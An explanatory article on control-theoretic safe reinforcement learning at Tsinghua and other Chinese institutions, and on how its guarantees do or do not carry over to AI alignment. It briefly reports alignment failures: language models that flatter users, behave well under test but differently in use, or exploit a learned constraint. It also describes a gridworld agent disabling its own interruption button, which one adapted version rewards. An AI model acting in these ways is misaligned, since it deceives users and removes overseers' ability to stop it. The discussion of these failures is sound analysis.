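# Control-Theoretic Safe Learning in Chinese Universities and Its Ties to AI Alignment

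## What control theory and alignment research each mean by safety

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to steer a system, such as a car, a drone or a chemical plant, by repeatedly measuring its condition and choosing an input each time. In safe learning, a part of this field shared with machine learning, a computer works out the steering rule from data or from trial and error while respecting limits. For example, a car must not hit the vehicle in front, and a drone must not leave its corridor. Several Chinese universities and institutes work on safe learning, often for vehicles and robots. Alignment research is a younger field. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems, today mainly language models, pursue what people intend, including when the goal is hard to specify or check. Researchers in both fields rely on reinforcement learning and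 say that they work on safety. Some results in one field carry over to the other, but how many depends first on what each field means by "safety".

Safety has a narrow meaning in control theory. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced it in 1977 for computer programs. Safety requires that bad things never happen, while the companion notion, liveness, requires that good things eventually do. A physical system is safe if it starts inside a chosen set of states and never leaves it. The theory takes this set as given, so whoever specifies it decides what counts as bad.

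### Policies, rewards and limits on average cost

A state, written s, is everything that matters about the system at one moment, for a car perhaps its position and speed. A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action a in each state. The reward r is a number that scores each step, and reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for the policy with the highest total reward. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form, which is to maximise

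J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here E stands for the average over many runs, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A Markov decision process, a model from the 1950s, consists of the states, actions, reward and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

An engineer could put safety into the reward by subtracting points for a crash. The trouble is the size of the penalty. With a small one, the best policy may be to drive fast and crash now and then; with a very large one, it may be to stay parked. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two matters apart. Each step also has a cost c, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the problem becomes

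maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_c(π) is the expected total cost and d is a limit that the engineer sets. A common way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight λ on the constraint. The algorithm maximises J(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d), raises λ while the cost is over the limit and lowers it while the cost is under. In effect it finds the size of the penalty as it goes along.

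The CMDP comes from operations research. Kallenberg and Ross worked on it in the 1980s, and a typical application was a telecommunications network whose operator wants short delays on a limited power budget. Papers on safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) still cite Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) for the definition. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues applied the idea to the neural-network policies of modern reinforcement learning. They described their algorithm as the first general-purpose policy search algorithm for the constrained problem to come with guarantees. A later algorithm, *ACPO* (2023), limits the long-run average cost per step rather than a discounted sum.

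All of these are expected-cost constraints, so a policy that sometimes causes harm can satisfy them if the harm is rare enough. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, the limit d is 0.05, and the policy crashes once in 100 runs. Leaving the discount aside, the average cost is 0.01, and even five crashes in 100 runs would stay within the limit. Limiting the average is sensible for delays in a telephone network, but it is not what most people mean by safety when the harm is a collision. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Tsinghua University, that an expected cost spreads the danger of one moment over the whole trip, while a car has to keep its distance at every moment.

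Setting the limit on expected cost to zero rules out crashes in theory, but it helps less in practice. A learning algorithm has to estimate the expected cost from a finite number of runs, and 100 runs without a crash are weak evidence that it is zero. A policy that crashes in 3 per cent of runs has about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 runs without crashing.

### The braking example and the feasible set

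A statewise constraint must hold at every state the system visits. Engineers write it as h(s) ≤ 0, where the function h is positive exactly when the system is over some limit. This is stricter than a constraint on an average. A state can satisfy it even when no available action can prevent a later violation, a difficulty that is harder to see when safety is measured by averages.

Take a cart on a straight track, with position x and speed v. Its motor can accelerate or brake by at most 0.5, and neither x nor v may exceed 5 in size. Control engineers call this system the double integrator. Yu and colleagues test their algorithm on it with these same numbers, because a standard numerical tool can compute the right answer for comparison. A cart that brakes with strength u needs v²/(2u) of track to stop, which for u = 0.5 is simply v². So a cart moving to the right can stay within its limits only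 if

x + v² ≤ 5

At (x, v) = (3, 1), the sum is 4. The cart brakes, comes to rest at position 4 after two seconds, and can stay there. At (3, 2), both numbers are still below 5, so a check of the present state alone would find nothing wrong. But the cart needs 4 units of track to stop and has only 2. Even with full braking from the start, it passes x = 5 after about 1.2 seconds, still moving at 1.4, and stops at 7, so no policy, however well trained, can keep it from passing 5.

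The feasible set consists of the states from which some policy can keep the system safe forever. For the cart, it covers about 42 per cent of the states that break no limit. From the rest, the cart will eventually break a limit under any policy. The highest speed in the feasible set is √10, a little under 3.2. The speed limit of 5 doesn't change the set, because any cart that can still stay within the position limit is already moving slower than that.

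Yu and colleagues describe the feasible set through a safety value function, the worst constraint violation that will occur from a given state under a given policy:

V(s) = the maximum of h over the present and all future states

A state is safe if its value is zero or below. For the cart, h is the larger of |x| and |v|, minus 5. Under the best policy, the value at (3, 1) is −1 because the cart never comes closer than 1 to the limit, and the value at (3, 2) is 2 because the cart overshoots the limit by 2. Only the worst moment determines this value, whereas J_c in the CMDP adds up costs, so a long stretch of low costs can dilute one bad moment.

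Planning ahead solves the problem only if the plan reaches far enough. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial from Tsinghua with co-authors at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. It includes a simulation of emergency braking in which the controller replans at every step but looks only five steps ahead. The early plans are short-sighted and keep pursuing the task. By step 4 the controller is doing all it can to avoid a violation, but the vehicle can no longer brake hard enough.

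### Reachability, barrier functions and barrier certificates

For the cart, an elementary formula for braking distance determines which states are feasible. Most real vehicles have more complicated dynamics, and control theorists have developed several general methods for finding their feasible states.

Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability computes the feasible set by solving for the best achievable worst case. In discrete time steps its central equation is

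V(s) = max{ h(s), min over actions of V(s′) }

where s′ is the next state. The worst violation from here on is either the one at this moment or the worst one from the next state onwards, provided the controller picks the best action. A computer can start with V = h and apply the equation repeatedly; each pass takes one more future step into account. In continuous time the equation turns into a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

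The approach comes from the mathematics of pursuit and evasion. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, treat the controller as one player and the disturbance, such as wind or another pilot, as its opponent. They give the opponent a small advantage, letting it react to the controller's current input, so that any error makes the danger zone too large rather than too small. In their example of two aircraft, the unsafe states are those in which the planes are within five miles of each other. The states that lead to them extend many miles ahead of an aircraft but hardly at all behind it, because it always flies forward.

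Computing power limits HJ reachability. The usual implementation stores V on a grid, and a grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for the two-variable cart and a trillion for a system with six variables. Mitchell and colleagues could examine systems of up to three dimensions interactively, and found four or five slow but feasible. Nearly two decades later, Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit for grid methods at six dimensions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reviews ways around this limit, chiefly for systems that split into smaller parts. Researchers can also train a neural network to approximate V, which connects reachability to reinforcement learning, and the Tsinghua group works on that connection.

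A control barrier function (CBF) is a function b of the state, zero or above inside a safe set, that limits which actions are allowed. At each moment the controller may choose only an action for which

rate of change of b ≥ −α(b)

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Deep inside the safe set b may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all. For a cart moving to the right, b = 5 − x − v² works, and with α(b) = b the condition turns into a ceiling on acceleration. At speed 1 and position 2 the ceiling is 0.5, the most the motor can deliver anyway, so the condition changes nothing. At position 3 the ceiling is 0 and the cart may no longer speed up. At position 4 it is −0.5, which means full braking.

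The obvious choice, b = 5 − x, does not work because it would count a cart at x = 5 with any positive speed as safe, even though no permitted input can hold it there, as *Backup Control Barrier Functions (2021)* explains. Finding a good b is generally the hard part. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note that there is no universal method and that valid CBFs often protect a set smaller than the full feasible set, which reduces performance.

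Once an engineer has a CBF, using it is comparatively easy. A separate task controller, which may be a neural network that doesn't account for safety, proposes an action, and a safety filter replaces it with the closest action that meets the CBF condition. HJ reachability also yields a filter. The version that Wang and colleagues call least restrictive leaves proposed actions unchanged until the system reaches the edge of the feasible set, where a safe controller takes over. This filter intervenes less often, but the motion can become jerky if the task controller keeps pushing the system towards the edge.

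The mathematics behind CBFs goes back to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a set if and only if its motion never points outwards at the boundary. Mathematicians rediscovered the result around 1970, and viability theory later extended it to systems with a controller. The modern CBF applies Nagumo's condition across the whole safe set, not just at the boundary. Ames and colleagues point out that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system out of the set, the same condition drives it back.

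With a barrier certificate the controller is already fixed, and the task is to prove that it is safe. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, set out the method in 2004 for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with switches between modes. They look for a function B of the state such that

- B ≤ 0 at every possible starting state
- B > 0 at every unsafe state
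- B never increases as the system moves

If a barrier certificate's value starts at or below zero, it cannot rise above zero, so the system cannot reach an unsafe state. Suppose the cart starts at position x ≤ 3 with speed v between 0 and 1, brakes fully until it stops, and then stands still. If the unsafe states are those beyond x = 5, then B = x + v² − 5 is a barrier certificate, because it is at most −1 at the start, constant while the cart brakes, and positive everywhere beyond x = 5. This proves, without simulation, that the cart stays safe from all of these infinitely many starting states.

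Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a looser version of the third condition, which restricts B only where B equals zero. More functions qualify, but the search for them is no longer a convex problem and has to be done iteratively. For polynomial systems, with the degree of the polynomials held fixed, the computational effort grows polynomially with the number of state variables, whereas for a grid it grows exponentially. A later paper, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, covers random disturbances, where the certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set. This bound is proved from a model, whereas the averages of a CMDP are estimated from runs.

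### Where alignment starts

Alignment researchers study systems whose failures nobody can define with an inequality such as x > 5. Today these are usually language models, which produce text and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. Developers shape their behaviour partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and that prediction serves as the reward. Failures include telling users what they like to hear, and behaving well under test but differently in use. In this field, safety depends on whether the system pursues what people intend, and finding out what they intend is part of the problem.

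Control theory and alignment research both use the vocabulary of policies and rewards, but control theory's guarantees rest on assumptions that alignment research often cannot make, so they may not carry over.

One requirement is a known state. Ganai and colleagues confine their survey to fully observable systems. This matters because, in the cart example, an error of 1 in the speed reading is enough to mistake (3, 2) for (3, 1). It is not clear what the state of a conversation would be. The text so far is on record, but the user's circumstances and plans for the answer are not. Developers can read every number inside their model, but they cannot reliably tell from those numbers what the model is aiming at.

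Control-theoretic methods also need a written constraint. Each formula above contains a function h, a cost c or a list of unsafe states that somebody has supplied. A distance and a threshold are enough to express "do not collide", but no such function exists for "do not deceive the user". Developers can try to learn one from human judgements, as Peking University's Safe RLHF does when it puts a learned cost into a CMDP, but a policy trained against a learned constraint may exploit its errors. Control theory offers little help with this problem, because computing the feasible set perfectly does not correct an error in h.

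The third assumption is a model of the dynamics, meaning how the state changes in response to an action. Wang and colleagues advise practitioners to choose a method based largely on whether such a model exists in closed form and how many state variables there are. They recommend reachability through reinforcement learning for a system that engineers can only observe from outside. This makes the method applicable to considerably more systems, but the result is an approximation, and Ganai and colleagues stress that someone still has to verify that it is a valid solution. For a chatbot, the dynamics would have to include how people react to what they read.

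The two fields overlap. Control theory has extensions for noise and bounded disturbances, and its assumption that the state is known can fail in physical systems too, as when a self-driving car's camera misses a pedestrian. Some rules for AI agents are also as easy to write down as the cart's. "Never delete this folder" is a statewise constraint, and a filter on the agent's commands could enforce it much as a CBF enforces a braking distance. Control-theoretic methods seem most likely to transfer in cases like this, and least likely where people disagree about the constraint or cannot recognise a violation.

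"AI control", a term from the alignment field for the oversight of possibly untrustworthy models, is a different subject from control theory.

### Anquan and the Chinese institutions

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security". A seat belt is an "anquan belt", cybersecurity is "network anquan", and safe reinforcement learning is "anquan reinforcement learning". "AI anquan" can refer to keeping robots clear of people, protecting models from hackers, regulating what chatbots may say about politics, or reducing the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. The body of a text usually makes the meaning clear, but the name of a grant or institute often does not, so a count of Chinese "AI safety" projects based on the word alone would combine quite different kinds of work.

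At Tsinghua University's School of Vehicle and Mobility, where Yu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did most of their work, researchers use "safety" as control engineers do, to mean that the vehicle satisfies its state constraints at every step. Groups that prove properties of controllers use the word in the same sense, including researchers at East China Normal University and at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *Safety verification of state/time-driven hybrid systems using barrier certificates*, Wang, Liu and colleagues construct certificates for systems that change mode when they reach a certain state or at a certain time. The Academy's Institute of Automation is a centre for adaptive dynamic programming, a relative of reinforcement learning that developed within control engineering. Peking University belongs with these institutions because its researchers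 began with constrained reinforcement learning for robots and then applied it to language models.

In all of these places, safety has an explicit mathematical form. That makes it possible to check whether a method, citation, researcher or grant has crossed from control theory into alignment, which would be hard with looser uses of the word. Much Chinese AI safety research deals with the content and security of language models and uses no control theory, so these places are not a cross-section of the field.

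## Tsinghua University: learning the set of states that can be kept safe

Shengbo Eben Li's group in Tsinghua University's School of Vehicle and Mobility studies automated driving, which has shaped how the group defines safety. One of its standard tasks is cruise control, in which a car follows another at a set distance. The state consists of the deviation from that distance and the difference in speed between the cars, which obey the same equations as the cart's position and speed. The deviation may not exceed a fixed length. In lane keeping, another of its tasks, the car may not stray from the middle of the lane by more than half the lane's width. Each constraint is one inequality on a length that sensors can measure, and nobody disputes what counts as a violation.

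Even in a task this simple, a controller can score well while letting the gap drift, because the cruise-control reward mainly penalises hard braking and acceleration. In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) ran a planning controller that maximised this reward and ignored the limit. It broke the limit from 21 per cent of the starting states, although a better controller could have stayed within the limit from every starting state.

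Yang and colleagues rank safety above reward. They first restrict the choice to policies that keep the largest possible set of states safe, then look for the highest reward among them.

This ranking depends on each policy having its own feasible set, the states from which that policy stays safe forever. A policy that only ever brakes the cart at half strength needs 2v² of track to stop instead of v². From position 3 at speed 1.2, the cart would stop at 5.88, past the limit of 5, while full braking would stop it at 4.44. The state therefore belongs to the feasible set but not to this policy's own feasible set. Training should enlarge the policy's set until the two match.

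The same outlook explains the group's criticism of expected-cost constraints. Yu and colleagues object that an average gives too little weight to a single dangerous moment. They add that engineers must choose the limit d by hand, relying on intuition, and that a sensible value changes from task to task. They do not object to limits on totals as such. An engineer can turn a budget, such as a battery's charge, into a statewise constraint by adding the remaining amount to the state and requiring that it never fall below zero.

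### Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning

Before Yu and colleagues presented their method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, others had combined HJ reachability with reinforcement learning. In 2019, Fisac and colleagues showed how to learn the solution of the reachability equation from experience. But a controller that follows that equation always takes the safest action, even far from any danger. A cart at rest at position 3 would never move to position 4, however much reward was there, because its margin would fall from 2 to 1. Methods built on CBFs let the controller pursue reward, but often only within a set of states that is smaller than safety requires.

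Yu and colleagues wanted one policy that earns reward inside the feasible set and takes the safest action only where it must. For this they needed the safety value function of whatever policy the algorithm currently has, not just of the safest one. The worst violation is again either the present one or the worst from the next state s′ onwards, so

V(s) = max{ h(s), V(s′) }

They call this the self-consistency condition. It looks like the reachability equation without the minimum over actions, and it holds for every policy, including bad ones. A neural network can therefore learn V much as networks learn expected reward. The algorithm records a step from s to s′, computes the right-hand side with the network's current estimate, and adjusts the network to move its output for s towards the result.

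To prove that this procedure settles down, Yu and colleagues replace the right-hand side with a discounted version:

(1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{ h(s), V(s′) }

Each update with this version reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. However, the discount also gives less weight to distant violations. If a system keeps a margin of 4 for 100 steps and then exceeds its limit by 2, the true safety value at the start is 2. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is about −1.8, which would count as safe.

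The optimisation problem treats starting states differently according to where they lie. Writing R(s) for the expected total discounted reward from s, it is:

- inside the feasible set, maximise R(s) subject to V(s) ≤ 0
- outside the feasible set, minimise V(s)

In the second case a violation is inevitable, so Yu and colleagues drop the reward and aim only to make the violation as small as possible.

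A CMDP has a single Lagrange multiplier because it has a single limit on an average. Here every state carries its own constraint, so the multiplier becomes a function λ(s), which a further neural network represents. Training looks for a balance in the quantity

average over starting states of −R(s) + λ(s)·V(s)

with the policy pushing it down and the multiplier pushing it up. Where the policy is comfortably safe, V(s) is negative, λ(s) falls towards zero and only reward counts. Near the edge of the feasible set, λ(s) settles at whatever weight keeps the policy from crossing.

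The varying multiplier λ(s) allows the algorithm to work even though the feasible set is unknown in advance. From an infeasible state, V(s) stays positive under every policy, so λ(s) grows until it reaches a cap that the designers set. If the cap is high enough, the reward term has little effect there and the policy minimises the violation. Yu and colleagues prove that the solution approaches that of the original problem as the cap goes to infinity.

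They also prove that if training starts from every state in the feasible set, any policy that meets all the constraints has the largest possible feasible set. For a car, this means practising every recoverable situation, including those where the only safe response is immediate full braking.

### Three learning speeds and the assumptions behind them

The algorithm learns the value estimates, the policy and the multiplier at the same time. The estimates describe the current policy, the policy depends on the estimates and the multiplier, and the multiplier depends on the policy's violations. If all of them changed at the same pace, each would have to adjust to others that were changing just as fast.

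Yu and colleagues therefore update the estimates of reward and safety fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier most slowly. The ratios between these speeds have to grow without limit over time, so that the estimates have effectively settled before the policy changes much, and the policy before the multiplier does. Under these conditions, the proof shows that training converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change can improve.

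The theorem holds under strong assumptions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and each action in a given state must lead to exactly one next state. The network must be able to represent a policy that satisfies the constraint from every feasible starting state. The learned functions must also be smooth in a technical sense.

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues describe how their experiments depart from the theory's assumptions. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the problems have infinitely many states. Whether neural networks in general have the required smoothness is an open question. The theory also requires learning rates whose sum is infinite, which is impossible in a finite training run.

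The theorem requires the learning rate for the value estimates to grow relative to the policy's, but in the quadrotor experiment it starts at five times the policy's rate and ends equal to it. The policy is still slower at the end, because it changes only at every fourth update.

### Tests against a known answer, and without one

For the cart, the set the algorithm learned closely matches the numerically computed one. Yu and colleagues compare it with the sets found by two planning controllers. One controller uses a CBF condition and finds a set smaller than the true one. The other constrains the final step of each plan and finds the true set, apart from small errors caused by its grid. This is the paper's strongest evidence about the feasible set itself, and it comes from a system with two variables.

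The second test uses a simulated quadrotor (a small drone) that moves only in a vertical plane. It has to follow a circle of radius 1 centred at height 1 while staying between heights 0.5 and 1.5. Two thirds of the circle lie outside this band, so for most of each lap the drone cannot both follow the circle closely and stay safe. The learning algorithm is not given the drone's dynamics or the whole path, only the next of 360 waypoints.

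Yu and colleagues ran five algorithms, each five times, all built on soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning method. Their algorithm ended with no violations, and its drone tracked the circle accurately where the band allowed. The version with a CBF also ended with no violations, but its drone only flew back and forth horizontally. The version with a "safety index", another hand-designed function for keeping a system away from danger, let the drone rise above the upper limit. The other two, which used an ordinary Lagrange multiplier on expected cost and a fixed penalty in the reward, earned more reward by breaking the constraint.

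Each evaluation consisted of flights from four starting positions where the drone could stay safe by hovering. Zero violations is a good result on that test, but the test samples few of the states a drone could be in.

The last tests used Safety-Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the controller receives sensor readings instead of the exact state. The robots must reach goals while avoiding hazard zones or pillars, and the largest task has 112 sensor readings and 12 action variables. The baselines were versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common method, with a Lagrange multiplier, a CBF, a safety index or no constraint. The Tsinghua algorithm had the lowest violation rates and comparable or better reward, while the violation rates of the CBF and safety-index versions fluctuated near zero without settling there. To compute its safety values, the algorithm estimated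 distance and speed from the sensors and considered only the nearest obstacle. The true feasible set in these tasks is unknown, so the experiments can show that violations are rare but not that the learned set is correct.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method aims for safety only after training has converged. Early in training, it violates constraints more often than a cautious method would, because it explores the boundary of the feasible set instead of staying well inside. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but a car learning on the road would risk accidents during this phase.

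### Policies that have not finished learning

Little of classical control theory applies to a partly trained policy. The theory's feasibility results concern model predictive control, in which the controller replans at every step and either solves the constrained problem or reports that it cannot. A neural network always outputs an action, even if that action violates the constraints.

The group's feasibility tutorial deals with this case. Yang and colleagues separate the real constraint, such as not hitting the car in front, from the constraint designers use in training, which may look different but must be at least as strict at the current step. They call a state initially feasible if some policy meets the training constraint from there now, and endlessly feasible if such a policy will also exist at every later step. Both terms also apply to a given policy.

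In Yang and colleagues' emergency-braking example, a policy with only 50 steps of training meets the training constraint at the first moment but fails it at the second. The car hasn't hit anything yet, and its next position is still allowed, but it will cross the real limit later. After 10,000 training steps, the car stays within the constraint throughout. They conclude that such failures happen either because the policy needs more training to get close enough to the best one, or because the constraint covers too few future steps, which more training does not fix.

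The Tsinghua researchers expect a policy's feasible set to start small and grow during training. A Lagrange multiplier does not ensure this growth because it guarantees a good result only at the end of training, and reward and violations can oscillate before then. Constrained Policy Optimization, by contrast, requires the policy to meet the full constraint at every update. An untrained policy usually cannot do this, so the algorithm has to stop optimizing reward until the violations are gone.

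### Feasible policy iteration

The group's proposal for steady growth is feasible policy iteration. Yang and colleagues first posted it in April 2023 and revised it until March 2025. It extends policy iteration, a textbook procedure that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Each round now has three steps:

1. Policy evaluation computes the expected total reward R(s) from every state.
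2. Region identification computes the policy's feasible set.
3. Region-wise improvement changes the policy by one rule inside that set and another rule outside it.

The second step uses a feasibility function, which is zero or below exactly on the policy's feasible set. The safety value function has this property, but Yang and colleagues mostly work with another one:

F(s) = γᴺ

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. F is 1 in a state that already breaks the limit and 0.99 one step before (for γ = 0.99), and it is 0 if no violation ever comes. It also satisfies a simple rule from one step to the next: F(s) is 1 if the limit is broken now, and γ·F(s′) otherwise.

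In the third step, if a state is inside the policy's feasible set, the new policy takes the highest-reward action among those that keep the next state inside the set. If the state is outside the set, the new policy takes the action that minimizes F at the next state, regardless of reward. This postpones the violation as long as possible or avoids it altogether.

The feasible set can't shrink under these rules. From any state in the old set, the new policy stays within that set, so the state remains feasible. The set also gains any outside state from which a single action leads into it. In the earlier example of the cart whose policy brakes at half strength, the next policy brakes fully wherever one moment of full braking would bring the cart to a state from which half braking is enough, so those states become feasible too. Repeating the update enlarges the set until it is as large as the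 dynamics allow.

Yang and colleagues prove this monotonic expansion and show that F approaches its best possible values geometrically, with the largest remaining error after k rounds at most γᵏ times the original one. Because F is a power of γ, this bound means that after k rounds the policy can keep the system safe for at least k steps from any state in the feasible set. In a finite deterministic problem with n states, a system that stays safe for n steps has started to repeat itself, so it stays safe forever. The policy's feasible set is therefore the largest one after at most n rounds.

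The corresponding result for reward is weaker than the convergence to the optimal safe policy described in the abstract. The theorem compares each policy with the best one that stays within the first policy's feasible set. If that set is small, the benchmark is low, and if it is empty, there is no benchmark. Yang and colleagues answer that any later policy can serve as the first one. Once the feasible set has grown large, the benchmark is close to the true optimum.

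In the finite case, a computer can store every value in a table. For continuous problems, Yang and colleagues replace the tables with neural networks and combine the method with SAC. They tested controllers on four driving and control tasks, starting each controller from a grid of feasible states and counting how often it broke a limit. The table shows the percentage of starts that led to a violation, averaged over three training runs.

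| Algorithm | Cruise control | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 4.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 2.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 100 |
| SAC with a hand-made CBF | 4.2 | 0 | 8.7 | 31.1 |
| Planner without the constraint | 20.8 | 43.5 | 17.4 | 100 |

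Feasible policy iteration is the only method with zero violations on all four tasks, although SAC with a Lagrange multiplier has violations on only one. The grids of starting states seem to have been coarse, since the percentages are consistent with 24 states for cruise control, 23 each for lane keeping and the pendulum, and 15 for the quadrotor. On a reward scale with a random policy at the bottom, feasible policy iteration came within 10 per cent of a long-horizon constrained planner on three tasks and fell 25 per cent short on lane keeping. On four harder robot tasks from Safety-Gym, its violations were near zero but not zero.

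Yang and colleagues also tested their method on four puzzles adapted from alignment research. The originals come from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a collection of small puzzles that Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, in which the reward leaves out something that people care about. In the puzzle about side effects, for instance, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and Yang and colleagues added the constraint that the box must not end up in a corner. The Tsinghua method soon reached zero violations and the best reward in all four puzzles, whereas a method using a Lagrange multiplier was slower and less steady.

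The modifications change what the puzzles measure. Leike and colleagues gave the agent a reward but judged it by a standard it could not see, to study what happens when the stated goal is incomplete. The Tsinghua versions turn that hidden standard into an explicit constraint, so the hard part of the original is already solved when training starts. In the original interruption puzzle, the agent can press a button that prevents people from interrupting it, and a safe agent leaves the button alone. In the Tsinghua version, the agent should press the button and then go on to its goal. That makes sense if an interruption is an obstacle, but it is the opposite of the behaviour the alignment researchers were looking for.

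### Reaching a goal without entering danger

Many states in a feasible set allow the system to stay safe but not to reach a destination. Exploring them wastes training time when the task requires reaching one. *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to reach-avoid problems, in which the system must reach a target without first entering an unsafe set.

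Their function equals γ raised to the number of steps until arrival if the system reaches the goal first, and the negative of γ raised to the number of steps until the violation if that comes first. It is zero if neither happens. The sign separates success from failure, and a larger positive value means a quicker arrival. The algorithm follows the same three steps as before, but in states with positive values it allows only actions that keep the value positive. Qin and colleagues prove that the set of these states never shrinks between rounds, again for deterministic dynamics, and that the method finishes in a finite number of rounds when there are finitely many states and actions.

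The goal gives the algorithm useful information early in training. In the cruise-control task, the older method identified no feasible states until 75,000 iterations, while the new one had identified some by 5,000. For the quadrotor, the figures were 150,000 and 5,000. Qin and colleagues report that their method converged on average three to five times faster than other safe RL algorithms, with near-zero violations on four Safety-Gym tasks.

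Cruise control has no natural end point, so the designers had to invent a goal function for it, and Qin and colleagues say that performance depends on how well they design it. Success also requires meeting the constraint only up to the moment of arrival. A car that reaches its destination too fast to stop before hitting a wall beyond it would therefore count as successful, unless the designer makes low speed part of the goal.

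### The safety paradox

All of these algorithms learn from experience which states are dangerous, but a policy encounters less danger as it improves. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that this prevents learned policies from reaching zero violations. A safer policy produces fewer examples of violations, so the estimate of the feasibility function gets worse, and the policy that relies on it becomes less safe. By contrast, an agent that gets better at finding a rare reward sees it more often and has more to learn from.

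The theoretical argument has two parts. Suppose the algorithm estimates F(s) by running the policy K times from s and averaging γᴺ, where the number of steps N has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ|·σ/√K + (ln γ)²·σ²/γ^μ

With γ = 0.99 and K = 100, the bound is about 3 per cent when violations occur after 50 steps on average with a standard deviation of 10. For a safer policy with a mean of 200 steps and a standard deviation of 50, the bound is over 190 per cent.

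The second part shows that safer policies do have a larger σ, but only for some states. Both policies must eventually break the constraint from these states, the states must be far enough from the violation, and each step must have at least a 50% chance of bringing the system closer to it. The result therefore describes policies that fail later rather than policies that never fail.

A rising upper bound doesn't prove that the error rises. The average of K independent runs is an unbiased estimate of F, so its error shrinks towards zero as K grows. The bound is loose because its second term doesn't depend on K, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the paradox than the bound is.

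The remedy is a second, "dual" policy trained to break the constraint. Both policies collect data. Whenever more than 95 per cent of recent states are feasible, the dual policy collects half of the data, and the total amount stays the same. To keep its data useful, the method limits how far the two policies may differ, so that the dual policy fails in situations the main policy might meet. The method also uses importance sampling, which weights each example by how likely the main policy would have been to produce it, although Yang and colleagues have to approximate this weight from a single run.

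Yang and colleagues compared the method with eight other algorithms on 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, Peking University's successor to Safety-Gym, with five training runs per task. Averaged over all tasks, the method had the lowest cost, and its reward was almost as high as that of feasible policy iteration without the dual policy, which had the highest. Violations made up less than 1 per cent of the stored examples in nearly every task without the dual policy, and adding it made the share about ten times higher in most tasks. In four tasks, they also compared the estimated feasibility function with the true values on 100,000 states. The errors clustered tightly around zero with the dual policy and spread much more widely without it.

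This evidence supports the claim that more examples of failure improve the estimate. The method deliberately causes failures during training, and Yang and colleagues say they designed it for simulators, where a crash does no damage. The result therefore depends on how well the simulator matches the real vehicle, and these experiments don't test that match.

### How far the guarantees reach

The guarantees claimed throughout this work hold for finite deterministic problems, where feasible policy iteration finds the largest feasible set and its own feasible set never shrinks along the way. When neural networks replace the tables, these properties have to be tested by experiment. In the group's safety paradox experiments, feasible policy iteration with networks still had sudden spikes in cost at the end of training, which would not happen if the policy's feasible set only ever expanded.

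One reason is a small change in the definition of safety. The feasibility function should be exactly zero in a safe state, but a network's output almost never is, so the group counts a state as feasible if the output is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, γᴺ drops below 0.1 once the first violation is more than 229 steps away, so the program replaces "safe forever" with "safe for the next 229 steps". Yang and colleagues justify this for systems in which avoiding a violation for some finite time means avoiding it for good, such as braking, where a car either stops in time or doesn't. The justification is weaker where danger builds up slowly, as when a battery runs down.

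When outcomes are random, the threshold has the same weakness that the group criticises in expected-cost constraints. In the safety paradox paper, F is an average over possible futures. If an action has a 9 per cent chance of causing a crash at the next step and is otherwise perfectly safe, F is about 0.09, and the action is allowed. As with the limit in a CMDP, someone has to choose by hand how much rare harm is acceptable. The group did use the same threshold in every task, though, whereas the limit in a CMDP usually needs adjusting each time.

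The proofs also depend on the model of the environment being accurate. In the cruise-control task, the car in front keeps a constant speed, so a policy with a perfect feasible set for this model may still be unable to stay safe if that car brakes hard. The game formulation of HJ reachability covers such cases, but its feasible set is smaller.

The evidence that a trained network is right comes from test runs and, for systems with a few variables, from comparisons with a computed answer. Neither shows that the network is right about untested states. Showing that would take a separate proof about the finished controller, covering every state the network marks as safe.

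## Formal verification groups: proving that a controller stays safe

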